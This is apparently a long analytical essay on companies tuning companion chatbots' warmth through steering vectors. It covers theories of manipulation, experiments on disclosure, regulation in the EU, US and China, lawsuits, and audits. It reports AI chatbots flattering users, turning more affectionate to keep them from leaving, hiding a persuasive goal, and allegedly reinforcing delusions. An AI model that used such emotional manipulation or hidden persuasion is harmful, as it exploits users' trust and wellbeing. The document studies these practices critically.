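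Klenk objects in *(Online) Manipulation* that plenty of manipulation happens in the open. A father tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. A marketing expert nearing thirty sees advertisements for baby products, knows exactly why she is seeing them, and still begins to doubt her plan not to have children. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who can't resist an open influence has been coerced, while someone who could resist but doesn't has merely acted on bad reasons. That seems strained for the marketing expert, since nobody forced her and an advertisement for nappies hardly gives her a reason to have a child.

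Klenk also objects on practical grounds that if manipulation disappears as soon as the target sees through it, the easy remedy is to educate the public, and the manipulators can carry on as before. On his own account, a manipulator is someone who wants another person to do, think or feel something and doesn't care whether the method shows that person any reasons for it. He first called this carelessness. His later post *Rethinking Manipulation* drops the word because it suggests laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care.

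Robert Noggle looks instead at what happens in the target's mind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his 1996 account covers attempts to give someone, for example, a false belief or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. His 2025 version covers any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of acting against one's better judgement. This lets him include nagging and emotional blackmail, which don't rely on deception, although it is not yet clear that such pressure works by weakening people's resolve.

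An older idea, that manipulation bypasses reason, is hard to apply to warmth. Few influences bypass reason completely. But if any non-rational influence counts as manipulation, so does dressing up for a date, which makes a good impression without giving much evidence of what someone is like. A friendly tone is similar, so friendliness alone doesn't make it manipulative.

### Three ways to set the warmth

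The table shows whether each practice would count as manipulation under these philosophers' accounts. The answers are fairly clear, although none of the philosophers was writing about steering vectors.

| Practice | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Inducing a mistake (Noggle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user picks a warm setting | No | No | Not usually |
| A company sets the warmth that gave the longest sessions | Yes, unless users know why | Yes | Only if it misleads users or weakens their resolve |
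| A company raises the warmth when a user tries to leave | Yes, unless users know | Yes | Probably |

A user who picks a warm setting has chosen that influence herself, but this could still go wrong if the setting has effects she didn't choose. Steering a model towards warmth can also make it more sycophantic, so it may agree with her when she only wanted it to be kind.

The accounts disagree most about a company that sets its chatbot's warmth according to how long sessions last. Some users already assume that every app wants to keep them, so nothing important is hidden from them. Others mistake the warmth for good service, and an honest notice would correct them. For Klenk, the notice does not change how the company chose the setting. The company kept it because people stayed, and would have kept it whether or not the warmth showed anyone a good reason to stay.

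Klenk doesn't define manipulation as wrong, however. He thinks parents manipulate small children when they use whatever works to get them to put on a coat, and he suspects that this is often permissible. A therapy app that uses warmth to get patients through dull exercises might also count as manipulative. A regulator who adopted his definition would therefore still have to decide which manipulation to forbid.

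Susser and colleagues discuss a close parallel to the third practice: Uber's messages to drivers who were logging off, which asked if they were sure or told them how close they were to earning a round sum. Susser and colleagues judge that this wasn't manipulation, because drivers could see the point of the messages and the messages weren't closely targeted. They would worry if Uber secretly timed such messages to a driver's unpaid bills. A chatbot tuned to sound more tender just as its user is about to log off for the night is more like that secret version.

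If the company told the user that it tunes the chatbot's warmth, there would be little left to object to on the hidden-influence account of manipulation. But she may have decided to go to sleep, know why the chatbot has started to sound sad, and stay up with it anyway. Noggle could still call that a mistake that the company induced. So the value of a notice depends partly on whether people can resist an influence they know about, which experiments can test.

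### Knowing that it is an AI

Labelling a message as AI-written doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that the author was an expert AI model and others that it was a human policy expert, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it.

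The messages raised support by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, far too small to distinguish from zero, although 94.6 per cent of the people who saw the AI label believed it. Older people, however, reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one, an exception missing from the paper's abstract.

Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI rather than a human. But Gallegos and colleagues measured whether messages changed people's minds, which is poorly predicted by how persuasive people judge an argument to be. Their messages were factual and logical, and they expect that a label might do more to weaken a more personal, human-sounding appeal. That would matter for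 a companion app, whose chatbot sounds personal all the time.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested an AI label in live conversation. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each talked for two to six turns with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Without a label, the chatbot moved their opinions by 12.6 points out of 100. With a card before the chat and a banner throughout it, both saying that the content was AI-generated, it moved them by 13.1 points. The experiment ruled out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

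The label failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, including the one with no label, 98 to 99 per cent said so afterwards. Nearly 30 per cent of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one.

Participants in Kirk and colleagues' month-long steering trial also knew they were talking to an AI, since the questionnaires called it one, but they still became more attached to the relationship-seeking versions. Telling people that a companion is an AI may protect those who mistake it for a human, but the attachment in this trial didn't depend on that confusion.

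### Knowing what it is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same card and banner, but this time the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions: the position it would argue for, the method it would use and the order not to reveal its goal. In this group the chatbot moved opinions by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the others.

People who had read the instructions argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they didn't get angrier or cut the conversation short. They also rated the chatbot 5 points colder out of 100, although it behaved identically with everyone. If a company explained why it had spent money on making its chatbot seem warm, users would find the chatbot somewhat less warm.

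The experiment can't show which part of the card caused the effect. Reading that a chatbot has been instructed to hide its purpose would make most people wary, but a milder statement of intent might do much less. The effect could also wear off in people who see the same card every day.

A warning had less effect in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people who often read e-books choose one to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4 per cent chose a sponsored book, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot told to promote those books, 61.2 per cent did.

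Another group got a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each one. In that group, 55.5 per cent still chose a sponsored book, a fall of 5.7 points that wasn't statistically significant. The published margins of error are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so the warning and labels may have helped somewhat but can't have removed most of the effect.

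Disclosure worked much better against the political campaign, possibly because shoppers are used to sponsored results and don't much mind them. The disclosures also differed in content. Shoppers learned which books the chatbot would push, whereas the card in the political experiment showed how the chatbot would try to persuade people. Shoppers also lose little by following a recommendation when one novel may be as good as another.

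Later in the same study, people could swap their book for a dollar. The researchers then explained the whole experiment and offered the choice again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in every group that had talked with a persuasive chatbot, including among people who had received the warning. This suggests that the warning had left out something that mattered to them.

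Both experiments concern a chatbot that argues for something. A person who learns its purpose can look for the weak point in the argument, or ask about the books it didn't mention. With warmth, she has no claim to check. Even if she reminds herself that a company chose the affection, she may still feel it, just as people cry at films they know are scripted. I therefore expect a notice about warmth to change what people think of the company more than what they feel towards the chatbot, but this is a guess until somebody tests it.

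### Can reminders do harm?

Some policies require chatbots to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises a February 2026 paper on these reminders by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They expect little benefit for people who deliberately seek out a chatbot to talk to, and they worry that the reminders could add to isolated people's distress.

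A widower who tells a chatbot about his wife at two in the morning already knows that it isn't a person. A message saying so in the middle of the story may mostly remind him that no person is there. But the paper is an opinion piece and reports no experiment showing this effect. It accepts that reminders can be useful in some contexts if the wording and timing are right. According to Michigan State University (2026), the paper calls for research on the best wording and on how reminders affect emotional dependence.

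A small study shows that people react very differently to learning how a companion works. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 adults chat for a month with "Day", a companion the researchers had built. Day had a goal for each conversation, which participants didn't know at first. In interviews afterwards, the researchers gradually showed participants Day's instructions, its goals and its profile of each of them. Some felt empowered, while others felt a disenchantment that Yun and colleagues compare to seeing a puppet's strings.

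Disenchantment isn't always harmful. Someone who feels let down when she learns why her companion chatbot kept asking about her feelings may have learned something she needed to know. For someone with nobody else to talk to, the same discovery could be a real loss. With 22 participants, the study can show that both reactions happen, but not who is likely to have which.

Yun and colleagues conclude that a companion should explain itself when the user asks, and otherwise let her enjoy the conversation. This would spare the widower his reminder. But it wouldn't help a user who doesn't know there is anything to ask about, so a company would still have to tell her once that the explanation exists.

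### What would an honest notice say?

"Disclosure" could mean at least four different things here, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

| What users learn | Evidence on its effect |
|---|---|
| The chatbot is an AI | Almost no effect on persuasion in the experiments by Gallegos and colleagues and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
| The company adjusts its tone | No direct test |
| What the company tested the adjustment to increase | No direct test; revealing a chatbot's persuasive purpose halved its effect in one experiment, and a sponsorship warning had little effect in another |
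| The adjustment differs between users or changes during a conversation | No direct test |

Telling users only that the company adjusts the chatbot's tone would probably achieve little, because most people would expect a company to decide how its product talks. The purpose of the adjustment is less obvious, and users cannot tell on their own that their chatbot treats them differently from other people.

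A short notice could cover all of this except the fact that the chatbot is an AI, which users will mostly know. For example:

> We adjust how warm and affectionate this chatbot sounds, and your setting may differ from other people's or change while you chat. We chose these settings because they kept people in our tests chatting for longer.

This disclosure is more candid than most companies would like, but it leaves a lot out. A user wouldn't learn from it that the warmth goes up when she says goodbye, whether the longer chats did anyone any good, whether the chatbot agrees with more of her mistakes when it is set to be warmer, or how to turn the setting off. Users could even read its second sentence as a recommendation, since people tend to spend longer on things they enjoy.

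Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote their chatbot's instructions word for word. A company that steers its chatbot has no such text, and users would not understand "strength 0.5 at layer 31", so it has to describe the purpose in its own words. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure of purpose relies on what the deployer chooses to report, and they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

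A company could also use the notice's wording to manipulate users, by testing twenty versions and keeping the one that loses the fewest of them. Klenk (2023) argues in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* that transparency itself becomes manipulative when an organisation uses it without caring whether it reveals reasons to people. He builds on another philosopher's example, the FICO credit score used by most American lenders. Because the public knows roughly what the score rewards, people may come to see its standards as natural and stop asking whether they are fair. Seeing a notice about engagement targets every day might similarly make it seem normal for a confidant to have such targets.

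The timing of the disclosure also matters. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an interface that puts a flag beside individual messages, which the user can open to read about the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it. Such flags make more sense when the warmth rises at a particular moment. For example, a flag could read, "We have just made this chatbot more affectionate because you said goodbye." A constant level of warmth affects every message, so flags would soon become clutter.

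The best argument for requiring companies to disclose that the warmth is tuned may be that few would want to. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who learned the chatbot's purpose found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, by about a third of a point on each rating scale. A company that expects this reaction might give up the practice, which would protect even users who never read notices.

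### Letting users set the tone

Users who are told that the warmth is tuned must still resist it themselves, unless they also have a control that lets them change it. ChatGPT's Warmth menu is already a simple version of such a control. Yun and colleagues propose broader controls that would also let people adjust how much a companion takes the initiative and what it remembers. Their study explored how people felt about control in conversation, but it didn't test whether such settings leave them better off.

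The control has to be outside the conversation, because a strongly steered model may barely change its manner when a user asks it to. A menu setting can change the steering strength directly.

A right to a neutral mode would go further and require every companion app to offer a version without the added warmth, but someone would first have to define "neutral". Turning the steering off might not be enough, since ordinary models have been getting warmer even without it. A neutral mode could instead aim for a fixed, low level of relationship-seeking, but many people would find that unpleasant, and a company might willingly offer a mode so curt that users would turn it off. A more useful minimum might be a promise to keep the warmth at the level the user chose, whatever she says and however close she is to leaving.

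Control also shares a weakness with disclosure, since people may knowingly choose what later harms them. A lonely user offered a choice between More and Less will probably pick More, which may make her feel better tonight but leave her worse off next year. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues describe this as a dilemma between immediate and long-term well-being, and add that people's preferences develop through the relationship itself. After three months with an affectionate companion, a user's wish to keep it affectionate has been partly shaped by the companion, so it is weaker evidence of what is good for her than the choice she would have made on the first day.

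That isn't a good enough reason to take the choice away. People also choose sad novels, late nights and difficult friends, and the month-long trial found no average harm to emotional health from the warmer chatbots. Removing the warm setting would take comfort from many people to protect a few whom nobody can yet identify. But the objection is a reason to offer the choice at better times. An app could ask users on the first day, before they become attached, and again after a month. It could also let a user decide at noon that the chatbot should say a plain goodnight at eleven that night, and keep to that decision even if she then asks it to stay a little longer.

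## Which laws reach the emotional design of a chatbot?

Most laws on companion chatbots require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a plan for users who mention suicide. A company can meet both requirements no matter how affectionate its chatbot is. A few newer rules cover the affection itself, but the American ones mainly protect children, and the strictest of these, New York's, takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of the main regimes in the European Union, the United States or China specifically requires a company to tell its users that it has changed a model's activations.

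Suppose a company steers the model in its companion app towards affection at a strength of 0.3. It tries 0.5 on some users, finds that they stay longer, and moves everyone to 0.5. It already tells users that the chatbot is an AI and refers suicidal users to a helpline. The table shows which rules would matter to this company as of December 2026.

| Rule | Applies from | What it governs | Who enforces it | Must the company reveal the change? |
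|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 | Manipulative techniques that cause significant harm | National authorities | Only if investigated |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | Disclosure | National authorities | No |
| EU consumer law | Long in force | Unfair influence on consumers' decisions | Consumer authorities, courts | Only if silence misleads users |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Disclosure, crisis response | Injured users | No |
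| California SB 1119 | July 2027 | Design, as it affects children | Prosecutors, injured children and their parents | Perhaps to an auditor |
| New York Article 47 | November 2025 | Disclosure, crisis response | Attorney general | No |
| New York Article 48 | January 2027 | Design, judged by the chatbot's replies | Attorney general | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Long in force | Deception and unfair injury | Federal Trade Commission | Only if asked, or if silence deceives users |
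| China's interim measures | July 2026 | Design, excessive use, crisis response | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Perhaps to regulators |

### Europe's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI outright, including some kinds of manipulation under Article 5(1)(a). A practice must meet all of the article's conditions to be banned, according to a summary of the European Commission's guidelines by Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm.

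The prohibition applies only if the company uses a technique that is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. "Subliminal" fits steering badly, because users can read every affectionate word even though they can't see the vector. "Purposefully manipulative" fits better. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines apply this term to techniques that are designed to influence, alter or control behaviour, or that objectively aim to do so, while incidental manipulation may fall outside it. One example is a system that uses background sounds or images to make people anxious in order to influence what they do. Raising a chatbot's affection to keep people in an app is fairly similar. Steering also leaves better evidence of purpose than training does, because someone at this company compared settings of 0.3 and 0.5 and chose the one with longer sessions.

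The technique must also have the aim or effect of "materially distorting" people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. The company's own test shows that behaviour changed, but not that anyone's judgement suffered. Comfortable chairs also keep people in a café longer without impairing their judgement. The case would be stronger if users had said goodnight and meant to leave, but were still typing forty minutes later.

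The ban also requires significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, which the company's chatbot probably wouldn't meet. Twenty more minutes of pleasant conversation is hardly significant harm, and the company's lawyers could cite Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, which found no average damage to emotional health from relationship-seeking chatbots. But one of the examples of psychological harm in the Commission's guidelines is a companionship app whose emotional cues make people dependent on it, possibly leading to suicidal behaviour. The company would be in a much weaker position if it knew some of its users were getting worse and kept the setting.

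Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, but does require distorted behaviour and significant harm. Age covers teenagers, and disability may cover someone with severe depression. Loneliness, the weakness a companion app is best placed to exploit, isn't listed. The Act's examples of a social or economic situation are extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority, so a lonely widower with a good pension would have trouble showing that he qualifies.

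Fines for breaching Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. But the article does not require the company to report anything in advance, so an authority would first need a reason to investigate, such as complaints or a former employee's account.

### Notices, mood detection and consumer law

Article 50 of the same Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, but it has no rule about the AI's tone.

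Another part of Article 50 seems more likely to reach companies that adjust a chatbot's affection to the user's mood. Anyone who deploys an emotion recognition system must tell the people exposed to it. But the Act defines such a system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning measurements of the body or physical behaviour. The guidelines therefore cover systems that infer emotion from how a person types, but not those that infer it from what the person writes. If an app infers a user's mood from the message "I can't sleep again" and raises the steering strength, this rule doesn't require the deployer to tell her. The deployer must tell her if the app makes the same change after detecting sadness in her voice, but the notice need only cover the detection, not the steering.

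EU consumer law is vaguer and may reach further. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans practices that fall below professional standards and are likely to materially distort consumers' decisions. It also bans misleading omissions and undue influence. The Commission's guidance counts continuing to use a service as one of these decisions. An authority doesn't have to prove significant harm. It could argue that the company made the app more affectionate to prolong sessions and hid that reason from users. The company would reply that it made its product more enjoyable, as every company tries to do, and the directive doesn't make clear when that becomes undue influence.

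The European Commission is preparing a Digital Fairness Act to address manipulative and addictive design online, and has scheduled its proposal for late 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text before the act can become binding. Chatbots have become a more pressing subject for the act since January 2026, when OpenAI decided to put advertising in ChatGPT, because a company that sells advertisements gains when users stay longer.

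### American states move from notices to design

California's SB 243 was among the first laws on companion chatbots. Its text, reproduced by the law firm Sidley, requires a notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human, and a published protocol for suicidal users. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) highlights that SB 243 also lets injured people sue. According to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1702* (2026), New York's first companion law, Article 47 of its business code, requires a crisis protocol, as well as a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. The company in the example already complies with both laws, or could by adding a line of text, and neither law affects its choice of 0.5.

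By September 2026, 12 US states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that three were in force, in New York, California and Hawaii, and that the other nine would take effect in 2027. All 12 require a crisis protocol and disclosure that the chatbot is an AI. Ten have extra rules for minors, which generally require reasonable measures against emotional manipulation, dependency and manipulative ways of maximising engagement.

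These rules come closer to the example, but most concern cruder methods. Tobey and colleagues give points and rewards as an example of manipulative engagement, and a chatbot that discourages a child from asking adults for help as an example of emotional manipulation. Oregon's enrolled bill is more specific and requires reasonable measures to stop a companion from making statements to minors that "simulate emotional dependence on the user". A chatbot steered towards affection might well make such a statement, for example by telling a fourteen-year-old that it had missed her all day. Connecticut forbids offering a companion to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. A company's own tests of a higher steering strength could become evidence against it under that law, since they would show what it could have foreseen.

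New York then went further than any of them with a second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026. According to Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), the text of the new Article 48, lists 12 groups of "unsafe AI companion features". They include replies that suggest the chatbot experiences human emotions or imply a personal relationship with the user, emotional appeals, flattery, and unprompted questions about the user's feelings.

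Steering with Kirk and colleagues' relationship-seeking vector would put a chatbot in several of these categories at once. The law treats a reply, such as one telling a child that the chatbot loves her, the same way whether the company produced it by steering, prompting or training.

An operator may offer these features only to users it has confirmed, by an approved method, are not minors. Until the state issues detailed rules, a user's own declaration that he is an adult isn't enough. Adults who haven't proved their age are therefore supposed to get the children's version. Once they prove it, Article 48 doesn't limit how affectionate the chatbot can be with them.

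Raising the steering from 0.3 to 0.5 is therefore not itself a violation. The company might already have broken the law at 0.3, or even with no steering, because ordinary chatbots praise people and express sympathy. Its motive also hardly matters, because the provision on engagement covers only replies that put engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails. The company could legally choose a setting because people stayed longer, as long as the guardrails still worked.

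The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, plus any profits from the violation. If a court counted each child as one violation, an app that sent emotional appeals to 1,000 children could face a penalty of up to $25 million.

California took a different approach in September 2026 with SB 1119. According to the legislative digest published by CalMatters (2026), operators will have to assess the risks to minors from a companion chatbot's "design, configuration, and operation" before releasing a new or "substantially modified" version. They must also submit to independent child safety audits. These duties begin in July 2027. The law also replaces SB 243's provisions on minors.

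Steering strength is part of a chatbot's configuration, but whether raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 substantially modifies the chatbot is debatable. The company would call it a small adjustment to one number, but people in Kirk and colleagues' trial became most attached at 0.5. If the change counts as a substantial modification, SB 1119 would require the company to document the risks to minors before the release, and an auditor might learn about the steering vector. The attorney general can obtain the audit report for cause but must keep it confidential. SB 1119 is probably the American law most likely to reveal a change in activations to an outsider, though users still wouldn't hear about it.

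Legislatures elsewhere may copy either state. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year, and sorts them partly by whether they restrict emotional systems or the optimisation of engagement. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that companies are trying to influence the definitions in these bills and want rules that exempt some of their main products. Such exemptions could leave out much of the problem, because far more people told Kirk and colleagues that they used a general-purpose assistant than a dedicated companion. Brinsa points out that New York's definition can include general-purpose assistants.

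### Apps that offer therapy

A separate group of state laws covers AI in mental health care. Nevada, Utah and Illinois passed the first three in 2025, and according to Tobey and colleagues, Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont followed.

Illinois bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides the therapy, and it bars those professionals from letting AI conduct therapeutic conversations. Its professional licensing department can fine violators up to $10,000. Nevada forbids companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental health care. Utah allows mental-health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and it restricts both advertising and the sale of users' health information.

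Whether the therapy laws apply depends on what service the company offers or claims to offer. An app in Illinois that called its chatbot a therapist could break the law even without emotional steering. An app that called its chatbot a friend who is always there to listen might avoid the law however strongly it steered the chatbot's emotions, even if users told it the same things. The laws may therefore lead companies to describe their products as companions, and outside New York few rules limit how a companion may express affection towards adults.

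### Federal powers

The United States has no federal law specifically about companion chatbots. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) describes Congress as doing little to regulate AI while the states act. The best-known proposal, the GUARD Act, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. Senators introduced it in October 2025. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill still pending then must be reintroduced.

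The Federal Trade Commission can already act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and an omission can be deceptive too. If the app advertised a companion "designed around your well-being" but adjusted the companion's affection according to session length, the commission would have a fairly simple case. If the app made no such claim, the commission would have to show that the omission misled users.

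To be unfair, a practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Steering meets the requirement that the injury not be reasonably avoidable more easily than most designs, because people can't avoid a setting they don't know about. Proving the injury is again the difficult part, and the commission would probably need evidence of spending, lost sleep or worsening illness among the app's own users.

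The US Federal Trade Commission can demand information from companies without accusing them of an offence. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to answer questions about their companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, develop characters, and test for harm to children. A similar order could ask whether a company steers its models' emotional tone and why it chose the current strength of steering. The company would have to answer, but the public might never see the answer.

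### China regulates dependence

China has the broadest national rules on this subject. Five government bodies led by the Cyberspace Administration issued interim measures on human-like AI services in April 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* lists emotional dependency and psychological harm among the risks that prompted the measures.

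The measures took effect on 15 July. According to the state news agency Xinhua (2026), they cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude task-oriented ones such as customer service, work assistance and education. Platforms must detect emotional distress, intervene in crises and limit excessive use. The rules therefore apply to adults as well as children, and they treat long use itself as a possible problem. Because of this limit, the company in the example would have to explain to a regulator why it had picked a setting that made people stay longer.

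The draft was more explicit. It prohibited providers from designing services to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or make them addicted. It also required a security assessment when new technology greatly changed a service. The final measures still regulate design. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* classes their Article 10 as a design requirement.

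A rule about design goals suits steering unusually well because it covers the company's reason for choosing a setting and doesn't require proof that a particular user was harmed. But companies seldom write down addiction as a goal. This company would have written "session length" or "user satisfaction", and a regulator would have to decide whether that amounted to a goal of addiction.

Chinese lawyers have criticised the measures too. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the draft covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article on regulating these services more precisely, Dong and Wang (2026) find that the final version still needs clearer definitions. They also want it to separate the duties of direct and indirect providers, which would matter if one company supplied a model with an affection setting and another chose the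 strength. They think the measures identify vulnerable people too narrowly and want users' mental condition taken into account, which would cover some of the people whom the EU's list of vulnerabilities may miss.

### Cases about emotional design

Several lawsuits accuse companies of designing chatbots that create harmful attachment, though none is known to involve steering vectors. The most influential began in 2024, after a boy died by suicide. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the suit claims that Character.AI's chatbots fostered an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship with him and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including claims that the product's design was defective.

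*AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms. Settlements compensate families and may frighten other companies, but they leave open whether an affectionate manner can itself make a chatbot defective.

In October 2026, 40 attorneys general asked for protections in any sale of the bankrupt Character.AI. They were concerned that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors' access, and that the company holds private conversations about people's mental health and relationships. A buyer could change a steering strength even more easily than an access rule, and the conversations would help it work out which emotional tone keeps which people talking.

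Italy fined the maker of Replika €5 million under data protection law, but for reasons other than the chatbot's emotional design. Mills identifies inadequate age checks as part of the case. Advocacy groups have challenged Replika's emotional design more directly, in a 67-page complaint to the Federal Trade Commission. Such a complaint asks the commission to investigate and doesn't establish that the company broke the law.

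In the newest cases, eight states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT on 14 October 2026, in their own courts and under consumer protection law. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI engineered the chatbot to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping to plan violence. Iowa's attorney general accused the chatbot of being a "fake friend" to users. OpenAI replied that its protections for young people lead the industry and that it will keep adding safeguards.

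These suits follow the approach that states used against social media companies. They came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Florida had sued OpenAI in June, and Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects that suit to give other plaintiffs a model to follow and to show legislators which problems might need a statute.

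The eight states argue that people trusted the chatbot because it was agreeable, and were injured because of what it told them. A company whose affectionate chatbot gave no dangerous advice would be harder to sue on this theory. Lawsuits have one advantage over most of the statutes because courts can order companies to hand over internal documents. If a company had run a test comparing 0.3 with 0.5, a lawsuit could reveal its messages about the result, but only after somebody had been hurt badly enough to sue.

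### The case against stricter rules

New York's law shows how hard it is to write a rule about a chatbot's warmth. It doesn't define "flattery" or "emotional appeals". Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, told the Associated Press that this raises the question of "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Brinsa relays the Forum's example of a chatbot that tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that". This could be encouragement after a painful confession, or illegal flattery. The law covers features that produce such replies "at any point" in a conversation, so a single sentence might be enough to break it.

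The New York law also restricts the use of personal information that a user gave in an earlier session. If a child mentions a peanut allergy on Monday and asks about a chocolate bar on Tuesday, the chatbot may not be allowed to use what she said to warn her. Memory makes a chatbot feel more like a friend, which is presumably why the state restricted it. But memory had little effect on attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial, so the state may have given up a useful feature for a small gain.

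Tech:NYC, a business group whose members include Google and Meta, says that companies might have to restrict tutoring and homework tools. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected that an earlier version of the bill would impose strict liability on conduct that deceived no one, and that private lawsuits with punitive damages would discourage useful products. The final law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, so companies don't face private suits under it, but the meaning of its wording remains uncertain.

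Free expression is a more basic objection in the United States. A law that prohibits flattery or professed affection restricts a chatbot because of what it says, and American courts are usually suspicious of restrictions based on content. Companies can argue that choosing a chatbot's manner is a form of expression, and that adults have a right to receive affectionate messages if they want them. The trial judge in the Character.AI case wasn't prepared, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, but other courts may disagree. The federal government may also raise this objection. According to the law firm Nelson Mullins, an executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, partly on free speech grounds.

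Strict rules could also take support away from people who have little else. Some of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed used chatbots because they couldn't afford therapy. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier California bill, AB 1064, would have prohibited companion chatbots for minors if they were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, fearing that it could amount to a total ban on minors using these tools. A company facing a large penalty for one sentence may decide that it is safest to give a frightened teenager a phone number and end the conversation.

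These objections are strongest against rules that ban particular kinds of sentence. A narrower rule could forbid companies to make a chatbot more affectionate because a user is trying to leave, or to choose an emotional setting mainly because it prolongs use. A chatbot could still tell a child that it was proud of her, and a mental-health service could still choose a patient tone because its users did better with it. But companies often have mixed reasons. If a steering strength of 0.5 led to both longer sessions and happier users, a company could truthfully cite user happiness as a reason for choosing it. To enforce the rule, a regulator would need the company's test results, a record of when the steering strength changed, and a way to verify that record.

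## Could an auditor tell that a chatbot is being steered?

An auditor who can only chat with an app can find out whether its chatbot behaves manipulatively, but usually not whether a steering vector is the reason, because a prompt or extra training could produce the same replies. This is a black-box audit, in which the auditor sees only the system's inputs and outputs. Finding the cause takes a white-box audit, in which the auditor has access to the company's model parameters, activations or serving code.

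### Testing how the chatbot behaves

The simplest behavioural test is to send a chatbot one message and grade the reply. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) contains 368 such messages, covering 31 kinds of user behaviour found in Reddit posts about AI companions, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. A language model rated each reply for four traits that strengthen the user's bond with the chatbot, including flattery and attempts to keep the user talking, and four that set limits, such as suggesting a friend or a therapist.

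All the models tested strengthened their bond with users more than they limited it, with Google's Gemma-3 doing so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. The paper concludes that models set fewer limits as users become more vulnerable, but its results vary by model. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, set more limits with vulnerable users than Claude Sonnet 4 did.

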